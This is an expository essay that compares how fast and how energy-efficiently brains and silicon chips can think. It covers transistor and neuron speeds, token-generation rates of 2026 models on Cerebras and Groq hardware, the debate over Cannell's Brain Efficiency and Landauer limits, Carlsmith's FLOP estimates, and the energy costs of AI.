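Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and estimate a speed of thought. They write that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even fast neurons spike only a hundred times. If a machine needed a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one spike, it would still be faster by a factor of

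$$\frac{10^9}{100\times 1000} = 10{,}000$$

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, explains where the thousand comes from. The simplest digital brain would record which neurons are firing, and fixed circuits would work out which ones fire next. It would run at the full speed of its transistors, but it could not learn and would probably be too crude to do what a brain does. So Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that each neuron needs hundreds of transistors to represent its spike, and that these transistors have to change state 1,000 times in sequence, as if the spike went through 999 interactions on its way and each affected the next.

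Only serial depth enters into this calculation. Imitating a neuron might take millions of operations, but most could happen at the same time.

The thousand sequential switches cover only how a spike passes on information, not how a neuron "decides" whether to fire. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this and say they would be surprised if the decision required well over a thousand more. Another thousand would halve silicon's speed advantage to a factor of 5,000.

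The artificial network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a neuron, which had at most eight layers, gives a rough check. If each layer multiplies about a thousand inputs at once and then adds the products in pairs, which takes ten rounds, the network needs 88 arithmetic operations in a row, or about 350 clock cycles at four cycles each. The network predicted the neuron's output one millisecond at a time, so a machine with a billion cycles a second could run about 3,000 times as fast as the real neuron. This assumes that every neuron has its own circuits and that moving data between them takes no time. A thousandfold speedup is therefore a reasonable guess for the arithmetic, but moving data takes much of the time in real chips.

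A maximum of 100 spikes a second is too low, since some neurons can exceed 1,000. At a rate of 1,000, Bostrom's ratio falls to two million and Yudkowsky and Soares's to 1,000. But the maximum firing rate matters less here than the time a neuron takes to respond to another. At Feldman and Ballard's figure of 5 milliseconds, a chain of neurons completes 200 steps a second, the same rate Bostrom used. With that rate, Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation gives a ratio of 5,000.

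Signals in the long tracts of an adult's brain travel at 3 to 6 metres per second, and signals in a copper cable travel roughly 30 to 70 million times as fast. Signals are slower in the very fine wires inside a chip than in a cable because these wires, like axons, have high resistance and take time to charge. Engineers add amplifiers along the longer wires to renew the signal, much as the gaps in myelin renew a spike.

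### What a chip does in a billionth of a second

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil argues that clock rates are a misleading guide to AI speed because a chip does nothing useful in a single cycle.

Erdil's example is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the list by large tables of stored numbers. These matrix multiplications have to happen in order because each layer works on the previous layer's result. The tokens also have to be produced in order because each one depends on those before it.

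NVIDIA's A100 AI chip runs at 1.41 gigahertz. Getting data from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 cycles, and getting it from the next nearest takes 200 to 350 cycles. Because of these delays and the overhead of starting each operation, even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. One large enough to use most of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.

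Erdil assumes a model with 100 layers and two multiplications in a row in each. The time per token is then

$$t = 200\times 100\ \mu\text{s} = 20\ \text{ms}$$

which allows 50 tokens a second. During each token the clock ticks 28 million times. The estimate also assumes that each layer does two parts of its work side by side. If it did them one after the other, there would be about 400 multiplications in a row.

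| Multiplications in a row | Chip well used (100 µs each) | Shortest possible (4.5 µs each) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 ms, or 50 tokens a second | 0.9 ms, or about 1,100 tokens a second |
| 400 | 40 ms, or 25 tokens a second | 1.8 ms, or about 560 tokens a second |

A matrix multiplication is probably the closest equivalent to one step in a chain of neurons, since in both, many units add up their weighted inputs at the same time. The brain's step takes 5 milliseconds, so the A100 is 50 times as fast when it is well used and about 1,100 times as fast at best. If a neuron does the work of five to eight layers, the A100 is only 6 to 10 times as fast when well used and 140 to 220 times as fast at best.

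Erdil concludes that there is "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than humans. Erdil argues that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, while a model uses only 10¹¹ to 10¹² for each token, so a brain has enough capacity to produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But this estimate measures total capacity rather than serial speed, and nobody can write thousands of words a second.

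### Heat, memory and waiting

Clock rates stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, mainly because of heat. A transistor releases heat every time it switches, so a faster clock heats the same area more. For decades, engineers compensated by lowering the voltage as they made transistors smaller. They could not continue because a transistor's current changes too gradually with voltage. A transistor that works at a very low voltage never shuts off fully, so it leaks current even when idle.

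In 2026 Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, doubled its clock rate from 1.4 to about 2.8 gigahertz using the same silicon, according to Gear Live. Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* mentions new power and cooling systems, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that the front half of each cabinet is now used only to deliver power. The new clock rate is still only 40 per cent faster than the one in Bostrom's 2014 comparison.

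Memory is often a worse bottleneck than the clock. As Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, explains, a model has to read its stored numbers again for each new token. The shortest time per token is therefore roughly

$$t_{\min} = \frac{\text{size of the model in memory}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

where the bandwidth is the amount of data that the chip can read each second. Gemma 4, a model that Google released in 2026, has a version with 31 billion parameters (the stored numbers). At one byte each, they occupy 31 gigabytes. A typical NVIDIA chip reads about 8 terabytes a second from the memory beside it, so one pass through the model takes at least 4 milliseconds, and a single chip can make no more than about 260 passes a second.

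The Cerebras wafer keeps the parameters on the chip itself and can read them 5,400 times as fast, by Talpade's figures. At that rate, reading all of Gemma 4 would take less than a microsecond. But a wafer holds only 44 gigabytes, and the largest models need far more.

Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, uses Kimi K3, a Chinese model with about 3 trillion parameters, to show how Cerebras deploys models of this size. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 1.5 terabytes, split into 93 layers of about 16 gigabytes each. Twenty-four layers need extra room to store information about the text so far, so each gets its own wafer. The other 69 fit two to a wafer, so the whole model needs 59 wafers. Each wafer passes its results to the next in about 2 microseconds.

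These hand-overs add up to about 116 microseconds per pass. Chieng puts the speed of such systems at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second or more. If each token takes one pass, a pass lasts 500 to 1,000 microseconds, of which the hand-overs take 12 to 23 per cent. A layer then takes roughly 5 to 11 microseconds, about 500 to 900 times less than a neuron's 5 milliseconds. The passes may be slower than this, because in some systems a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass.

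Signal travel time accounts for little of the delay between wafers, since a signal in a cable could travel 400 metres in 2 microseconds. NVIDIA attributes such delays partly to choosing a link, getting both ends ready and resolving conflicts when two chips need the same link. In the company's Groq 3 LPX system, software schedules every transfer to the exact clock cycle before the work begins, so the 256 chips can send data without first requesting a link.

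### How fast a purpose-built machine could run

A commenter on Erdil's post who works on AI chips argues that existing hardware is slow because it reuses the same circuits. The commenter estimates that NVIDIA's H100 chip has about 560,000 multipliers, which are reused across all the connections in a model. Giving each connection in a 175-billion-connection model its own multiplier would take about 310,000 times as much silicon. By the commenter's estimate, such a machine could run one to two million times as fast as a brain, if a brain takes one or two thousand steps a second.

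The reply was that size would slow it down. A machine with 10¹⁵ multipliers, perhaps enough for a network as large as the brain, would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes more than 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a single clock for the whole machine could tick only about 300,000 times a second. The commenter answered that engineers would divide the machine into many chips with their own clocks and assign a group of chips to each layer. Most signals would then travel short distances, although they would still take time to pass between groups.

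Even on the pessimistic assumption that every step had to wait for light to travel a kilometre, a step would take 3.3 microseconds, compared with a neuron's 5 milliseconds. Signal speed alone would therefore still allow silicon to be about 1,500 times faster.

The commenter doesn't expect anyone to build such a machine, because the same silicon earns much more when many users share it. Physics probably allows a digital mind to think thousands of times as fast as a person, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim. But their claim that this would be possible "on current hardware" is true only in the sense that the transistors are fast enough. It would still require a machine designed for speed at almost any price, and a program for it to run.

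### Writing speeds in late 2026

Most people still use models at about the speed Erdil calculated. In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

Faster versions are also available. Claude Opus 5 has a mode that is about 2.5 times as fast. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has a mode up to eight times as fast as its standard one, which would be about 430 tokens a second. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol reaches up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, 14 times its standard speed. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters. The fastest of these models is the much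 smaller Gemma 4, for which Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens a second on NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX.

People read silently at about 4 words a second and speak at about 2.5. A fast typist produces 10 characters, or about 2 words, a second. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so the speeds compare as follows.

| | Tokens a second | Words a second | Times reading speed | Times speaking speed | Times fast typing |
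|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 54 | 40 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 560 | 140 | 225 | 280 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 740 | 180 | 290 | 370 |
| Gemma 4 on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 2,600 | 640 | 1,000 | 1,300 |

Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, was already running at 2,522 tokens a second in May 2025, according to an Artificial Analysis measurement that Cerebras announced. The bigger change is that models with a trillion parameters or more can now run at around 1,000 tokens a second.

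These results also show that Erdil's limit of 50 tokens a second came from cost, since it applied to chips that providers keep busy by processing many requests together. On the Cerebras system, Chieng explains, each wafer works on a different group of requests at any moment. Smaller groups make each request faster but reduce the total number of tokens the system produces. A provider can offer more speed if customers will pay for it.

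Writing speed is an imperfect measure of thinking speed, because a model often writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, which the user may never see. At 3,431 tokens a second, 5,000 tokens take about 1.5 seconds, but at the standard speed of GPT-6 Astra they take more than a minute and a half. A person who solves the same problem in a minute is faster than GPT-6 Astra at that speed, even though the model writes 20 times as fast as the person.

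Models can also be slow to start answering. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra took 2.46 seconds to produce the first token of an answer, while the people in Thorpe's animal experiment typically responded in 445 milliseconds. The tasks were different, and some of the model's delay may come from the network or from waiting for a free chip, but a system built from much faster parts can still be slower to react.

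Silicon's advantage is far larger for arithmetic than for writing. A commenter on Erdil's post estimates that a language model writes about 20 times as fast as a person, while a computer multiplies large numbers at least ten billion times as fast. A chip has circuits that multiply numbers directly in a few cycles, whereas a language model needs hundreds of matrix multiplications in a row to produce each token. Yudkowsky and Soares use the pocket calculator to show how fast computers are once people know how to make them do the right calculations, which is a fair example of what silicon can do but a poor guide to how fast a language model thinks.

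### Faster work and more workers

Speeding up a model does not speed up everything it has to do. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) describes a test that Cerebras ran on 31 July 2026 with GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks. The Ultrafast mode finished them 5.6 times as fast as the standard mode, with no loss of quality. If it generated tokens 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that about 12 per cent of the original time went on something else, such as running programs. In that case, even a model that generated tokens instantly would have finished the tasks at most about nine times as fast.

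The same company also compared two models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode answered them all in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes with comparable accuracy. But the questions are independent, so a hundred copies of the slower model, each running at its usual speed and doing an equal share of the work, could have finished in about 47 minutes.

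Bostrom distinguishes these two kinds of advantage. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster, while a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that divide up the work. *Superintelligence 5*, notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of searching for a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching separately would find it only slightly sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search.

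According to the notes, companies and governments often respond more slowly than the people in them because their members have to communicate. Teams of AI agents also have to communicate, although they can exchange messages faster than people can. A project's total duration doesn't show how much of any speedup came from faster agents and how much from using more of them. The distinction matters most for work such as a long proof, in which each step may depend on the one before and extra agents have little to do.

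### Size, copies and errors

Faster signals also allow a larger mind. Bostrom considers a system in which a signal must be able to reach any part and return within 10 milliseconds. At 120 metres per second, the signal can travel 60 centimetres each way, so the system must fit in a sphere 60 centimetres across. An electronic system could be about 1,000 kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet. Most human brains would be too large to meet the 10-millisecond limit, because at 3 to 6 metres per second a signal covers only 1.5 to 3 centimetres in the 5 milliseconds available each way. Kaj Sotala adds that a digital mind, unlike a human one, could move to more powerful hardware.

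Software can also be copied exactly, including everything it has learned, whereas each new human starts without any of its parents' knowledge. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of one program that pool their memories every hour, so each knows what the others have learned. This would work only between minds that store knowledge in the same format, and Bostrom doubts that the first digital copies of human brains could do it.

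Digital hardware also makes errors, but it can remove them before they build up. Each logic gate treats a slightly wrong voltage as a 0 or 1 and outputs a corrected voltage. An axon similarly restores a spike to full size as it travels, but nothing restores the spike's timing. A processor's clock restores timing by making every result wait for the next tick.

Extra copies of a bit can correct most of the remaining errors. If three copies each have a chance p of being wrong, independently of one another, the majority is wrong with a probability of

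$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If three copies of a bit each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a majority vote among them is wrong about three times in a million. Computer memory usually needs less duplication, since 8 extra bits are enough to correct any single error in a group of 64. Bostrom suggests that brains have to spread each bit of information over several neurons because their parts are less reliable, so reliable hardware could do the same work with fewer parts. Averaging a signal over three neurons with independent noise reduces that noise by only 42 per cent.

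## Is slowness the price of energy efficiency?

If a brain ran a thousand times as fast, it would do a thousand times as much work each second and, on the simplest assumption, use a thousand times as much power, which no animal could supply. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues that slow neurons are therefore a sensible use of a small energy supply. A prize contest in 2023 drew more than a hundred comments on the essay's physics.

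### From 10 watts to 10 megawatts

Cannell starts from the Landauer limit, the least energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit:

$$E_{\min} = kT\ln 2$$

At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.02 electronvolts. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through one volt.) Cannell argues that real devices need more, because heat can flip a bit that uses so little energy. By his figures, a switch that works with 0.02 electronvolts is wrong 49 per cent of the time, and one that works with 0.1 is wrong 1 per cent. Reliable computing takes about 1 electronvolt per bit.

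Cannell then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that copy a bit from one to the next. At 1 electronvolt per tile, sending a bit along a millimetre of wire takes about 160 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). He rounds this to 100 and gives 10 for less reliable signals. Wires on real chips use roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit over the same distance, and he takes the match as support for the model.

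For the brain, his figures imply about 10¹⁸ nanometres of axons and dendrites, which is a million kilometres, carrying 10 bits a second. At 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, the wiring needs at least

$$10^{18}\times 10\times 10^{-19} = 1\ \text{watt}$$

Cannell assumes that each synaptic event multiplies two numbers with 8-bit precision, which requires distinguishing 256 levels. A synapse represents a number by how many ions cross the membrane, and that count fluctuates by roughly its square root. Distinguishing 256 levels therefore takes around 256², or 65,000, ions, though Cannell estimates 100,000. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ events a second, the minimum power for all synapses is between 0.1 and 1 watt.

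On these figures, a brain that runs on 10 watts is within about a factor of ten of the minimum. It has little room to speed up by becoming more efficient, so a faster brain has to use more power. The present speed in the table is set at 1,000 steps a second, which is close to the highest firing rate of most neurons.

| Steps a second | Power for a whole brain | Heat per square metre of its surface | Share of a brain that 10 watts could run |
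|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10 W | 1 kW | all of it |
| 1 million | 10 kW | 1 MW | a thousandth |
| 1 billion | 10 MW | 1 GW | a millionth |

A brain running at a billion steps a second would be hotter than the surface of the Sun if it could lose heat only by radiation. That alone doesn't rule out such a machine, because engineers can pump heat away. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* calculated that water flowing fast through a network of fine pipes could remove 400 megawatts.

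The last column of the table matters more for an animal. A brain with a fixed energy supply can be large and slow or small and fast, and Cannell thinks large and slow is much better for an animal that learns. He estimates that the brain's 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses store about 5 bits each, or 10¹⁵ bits in total, about as much as a person takes in through the senses over a lifetime, after compression. A brain a millionth of the size could not store most of what it learned.

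Storing this knowledge in the synapses also saves energy. In a typical computer, the stored numbers are in memory chips about 3 centimetres from the processor. Cannell estimates that moving 10¹⁵ bits that far takes 3,000 joules, so doing this a hundred times a second would use 300 kilowatts. A brain has to send only the neurons' outputs over long distances, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of them.

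Cannell concludes only that a superintelligence would not be much faster than an artificial brain running on similar hardware at the same clock speed. An artificial brain that took a million steps a second would itself think a thousand times as fast as a person.

The wiring estimate is also weak because it assumes that an axon carries 10 bits a second. Cannell assumes that each synapse is active about once every two seconds. At that rate, and at Zheng and Meister's figure of 2 bits per spike, an axon would carry only 1 bit a second, and the minimum for the wiring would fall to 0.1 watts. At Lennie's average firing rate, it would be about 0.03 watts.

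### A cable that beats the minimum

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the post that announced the results, highlights a calculation by the commenter spxtr. If every wire must use at least 10 femtojoules to carry a bit one millimetre, then so must a coaxial cable, and manufacturers publish how much power their cables lose.

Suppose that 1 watt of signal enters 100 metres of a rigid coaxial cable at 5 gigahertz. Less than a tenth of it reaches the far end, and about 0.9 watts turns into heat. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the greatest rate at which the cable can carry information:

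$$C = B\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

Here B is the range of frequencies available (5 gigahertz), S is the power of the signal that arrives, and N is the power of the noise. If the only noise comes from the warmth of the cable, the signal is more than 3 billion times as strong as the noise, and the cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the heat by the number of bits and by the cable's length in millimetres gives

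$$\frac{0.9}{(1.6\times10^{11})\times 10^{5}} \approx 6\times10^{-17}\ \text{joules}$$

That is 0.06 femtojoules, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. A hundred times as much noise would raise this energy by only about a quarter. A weaker signal would use even less energy, because halving the power lowers the cable's capacity by only about 3 per cent.

Cannell replied that he was describing the ordinary wires inside chips and brains, not claiming a minimum energy for every way of sending a signal, and that real cable links use 1 to 5 femtojoules. According to spxtr, those figures include the electronics at each end. Cannell's first point is fair, since the essay exempts optical and superconducting links, and a thick cable would not fit inside a chip. But if the minimum applies only to wires of a certain kind, it comes from how engineers build them and not from thermodynamics.

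Steven Byrnes, one of the three winners, objected to treating a wire as a row of tiles that each copy a bit from their neighbour. If the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it, so no stretch of the wire copies a bit from the next. The second law of thermodynamics requires copying to release a minimum amount of heat because it reduces the possible combinations of two bits from four (00, 01, 10 or 11) to two (00 or 11). Two stretches of wire that always share a voltage only ever have two possible combinations, so this minimum doesn't apply to them.

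The tile model's match with real chips has a more ordinary explanation. To change the voltage of a wire, a chip has to charge the wire's capacitance, which takes energy

$$E = CV^2$$

A millimetre of chip wire has a capacitance of about 0.1 picofarads, and chips work at around half a volt, so each change in the wire's voltage takes about 25 femtojoules. Byrnes estimates that a wire could carry a readable signal at 0.7 millivolts, which would cut the energy about 500,000-fold. Chips use half a volt because their transistors need it to switch properly. Byrnes mentions an alternative, a microscopic mechanical switch that moves many charges at once and so responds to a much smaller voltage. Ion channels work on the same principle, with about a dozen charges.

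The formula also suggests that axons and chip wires use similar amounts of energy because two differences between them happen to nearly cancel out. Cannell thought this similarity a remarkable convergence between biology and engineering. A spike is about a fifth as large as the voltage on a chip, which reduces the energy 25-fold. But cell membranes are so thin that a millimetre of bare axon 0.3 micrometres wide has a capacitance of about 9 picofarads, some 90 times that of the chip wire. A spike therefore needs at least about 90 femtojoules per millimetre.

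Cannell maintained that Landauer's analysis applies to any medium with thermal noise, however signals travel through it, and the two sides never agreed. The contest's organiser had once given a talk on Cannell's views but became "much more skeptical" and judged the tile model "likely invalid". He still found many of the trade-offs between speed, memory and energy sensible and important. The prizes are weak evidence about who was right, because the organiser describes himself as a layman and awarded them for new and substantial arguments.

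### How far brains are from the Landauer limit

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* challenges the minimum for synapses as well. A bit needs extra energy to be reliable, but a machine could in principle recover most of it when erasing the bit, and only the 0.02 electronvolts of the Landauer limit must become heat. Moving a bit needs no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Nothing in physics requires a machine to multiply with noisy populations of ions. The essay calculates that a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs at most 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 by Cannell's method.

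Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which turn the energy of every bit into heat, and agreed that he should always have said so. Reversible computers recover that energy, but he doubts they will ever be practical at room temperature.

How efficient the brain looks depends heavily on this choice. If its 10 watts power 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, each event uses 10⁻¹³ joules.

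| What a synaptic event is equivalent to | Least energy | How much more the brain uses |
|---|---|---|
| An 8-bit multiplication with noisy ions | 6,000 eV | 100 times |
| A digital 8-bit multiplication at the Landauer limit | 0.32 eV | 2 million times |
| Erasing a single bit | 0.02 eV | 30 million times |

The first row is higher than Cannell's factor of ten because it uses the lower of his two counts of synaptic events and leaves out the wiring. The second is close to the factor of a million that Yudkowsky claimed. The brain could be fairly efficient for its kind of machine and still be a million times less efficient than physics allows. But nobody has built a computer anywhere near the lower two rows, so we can infer little from them about what engineers can do soon.

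### The energy neurons use per bit

In 1998, Simon Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson compared how much information cells in a blowfly's eye transmit with how much ATP their pumps need to restore the ions. Transmitting one bit took about 10,000 ATP molecules at a chemical synapse, and 1 to 10 million as a graded voltage in a whole cell. Since one ATP molecule supplies about 20 times kT, these amounts are roughly 300,000 to 300 million times the Landauer limit.

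The three also found that weak pathways, which carry little information, use less energy per bit than strong ones. Small neurons were similarly efficient in simulations by Sengupta and colleagues. This fits Cannell's broader picture of many slow parts, and it doesn't depend on his tiles.

William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021) estimated that the human cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much, for communication. Communication here means mainly sending spikes along axons and releasing transmitter. Even the computation used about 100 million times the theoretical minimum energy.

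The ratio of 35 depends on what counts as computation. Howarth and colleagues attribute half of the signalling energy to receiving cells, and counting all of that as computation would make the ratio much smaller.

Computers have a similar problem, and their figures are less ambiguous. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. Chips reduce the energy spent on fetching by using each fetched number many times, for instance by processing many users' requests together. Still, the claim that moving data uses more energy than computing with it is much better supported than the claim of a physical minimum.

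### Synaptic events and floating-point operations

Comparing a brain's efficiency with a chip's requires an estimate of how much a brain computes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated how many of these a computer would need to match the brain. One of his methods multiplies three uncertain numbers:

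- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second.
- Imitating what a synapse does with one spike takes 1 to 100 FLOPs.

The product runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent. Cannell calls the range unnecessarily wide and favours its middle.

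By the Landauer limit, a brain that uses 20 watts, the usual figure, can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Physicists whom Carlsmith consulted expected the real number to be far lower. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records Wolpert's view that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit and is probably very far from the limits of efficiency. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near the limit. Notes from another Open Philanthropy interview compare the method to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. The bound is valid and rules out some extreme views, but it is a poor estimate.

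Even a precise count of synaptic events would not be a count of FLOPs. A commenter on the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* points out that a machine's FLOP rate measures its output. A machine rated at a million FLOPs a second can take in a million pairs of numbers each second and return the answers. A person manages less than 0.008 FLOPs a second by that standard, since multiplying two such numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes. A synaptic event is an internal step with no fixed amount of useful output.

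Carlsmith's range is therefore an estimate of how much arithmetic is enough to do the brain's tasks by imitating its parts. It doesn't establish the minimum, because a different program might do the same tasks with far fewer operations.

### A small, fast part of the brain

Limited power doesn't explain why no part of any brain runs at a million steps a second, though it is a good reason not to run a whole brain that fast. On Cannell's figures, 1 watt could run about 8 million neurons at that speed, which is a thousand times as fast as normal. That is a ten-thousandth of the human brain, but many times as many neurons as a fruit fly has.

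Byrnes imagined an artificial mind arranged like this, with a large parallel processor and a small, fast serial one. A brain could use the serial processor to work through problems in which each step depends on the last. This would take about a tenth more energy, which does not look prohibitive. The serial processor would have little memory of its own, and we don't know how much it would have helped an animal.

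Low voltage does not explain the slowness of neurons either. Cannell calculates that transistors working at the brain's voltages could still switch about a thousand times as fast as neurons do. Ion channels cannot switch that fast however much energy is available, so the brain's lack of fast components seems to result more from its material than from a limited energy supply.

Cannell's rule that power rises in proportion to speed also overstates the energy needed for more modest increases. Neurons use much of their energy to hold their resting voltage, whether or not they fire, so Lennie's budget implies that a 625-fold increase in firing rate, to 100 spikes a second, would raise energy use only 79-fold.

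### Machines with power to spare

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan argue that energy limits machines too. They reason that a superintelligence would have to outdo a large population of people, on hardware orders of magnitude less efficient than brains. They conclude that it would probably need more energy than a highly industrialised country has available, so current kinds of computer are very unlikely to produce one in the foreseeable future.

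This depends on how inefficient the hardware is. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, lists NVIDIA's H100 chip, released in 2022, at up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs a second per watt. At that efficiency, 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second takes about 700 watts. The low end of Carlsmith's range takes 7 watts, which is less than a brain uses, and the high end takes 70 kilowatts.

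According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, and efficiency is still rising by roughly 40 per cent a year. After four more years at that pace, a chip would need under 200 watts to do what the H100 does with 700. These are peak figures for the chips alone, and chips account for less than half of an AI data centre's power, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

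On simple tasks, a brain and a chatbot already use similar amounts of energy. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A 10-watt brain uses that much in three and a half minutes, and a fast typist needs two and a half minutes to write 300 words. The rest of the typist's body uses about four times as much energy as the brain. But AI agents that reason at length use much more energy than a chatbot, and on a harder task the person might use less than the AI.

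Machines do not have to be as efficient as brains. A brain has to stay cool and run on the food its owner can find, but a single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and data centres contain many thousands of them. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compares birds with planes. Birds may fly further on the same energy, but planes are much faster and burn fuel that birds cannot use.

The electricity is also cheap compared with the hardware. At American prices of 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine using a thousand times the power of a 10-watt brain would cost $1.50 to $2 an hour to run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and its operating expenses at $0.9 billion a year. If the centre lasted five years, all its operating expenses together would be only about a tenth of the total cost.

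Greater speed also does not have to mean more energy per thought. In Cannell's model, a brain that runs a thousand times as fast uses 10 kilowatts but finishes a thousand hours of thinking in one hour, so it uses the same 10 kilowatt-hours as the slow brain does for that thinking. Real chips use somewhat more energy when they run faster, because they usually need a higher voltage. But for an owner who can supply the power, running one mind a thousand times as fast need not take much more energy than running a thousand minds at normal speed.

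Cannell objected that extra chips would provide more minds instead of faster ones. By his estimate, a brain-sized network would fill the memory of 1,000 of the chips available in 2021, which could run 1,000 copies of it at the brain's speed. A million chips would run a million copies. His objection holds if every chip's memory is full, since reading all of it takes a fixed time. But if one network is spread over more chips, each has less to read and finishes sooner, until delays between chips limit the speed. Cerebras's wafers trade memory for speed in this way.

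Stiefel and Coggan are right that AI's total energy use is becoming large. Ostrovsky reports that AI used tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, and that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues. All of American industry averaged 120 gigawatts in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Energy could therefore limit how many powerful systems run at once, or how fast companies can add more, well before it prevents anyone from building one.

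Meanwhile, the cost of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compared the cheapest ways to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that the cost has fallen about 13-fold a year, four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

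That example is a 750-fold drop, much faster than average. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts the typical fall at 47 per cent a quarter, which compounds to about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower figure of 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another.

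Prices also reflect competition and the cost of chips, so they measure energy use only indirectly. But more efficient chips cannot account for most of the fall, because improving by 40 per cent a year, they would take more than seven years to deliver a 13-fold saving. Much of the rest presumably comes from better software and smaller models that need fewer operations for the same result. Comparisons between brains and chips that assume a fixed number of operations omit these savings. Evolution may have made each synaptic event use fairly little energy for a device made of ions and proteins, but we do not know how many such events a given thought requires.
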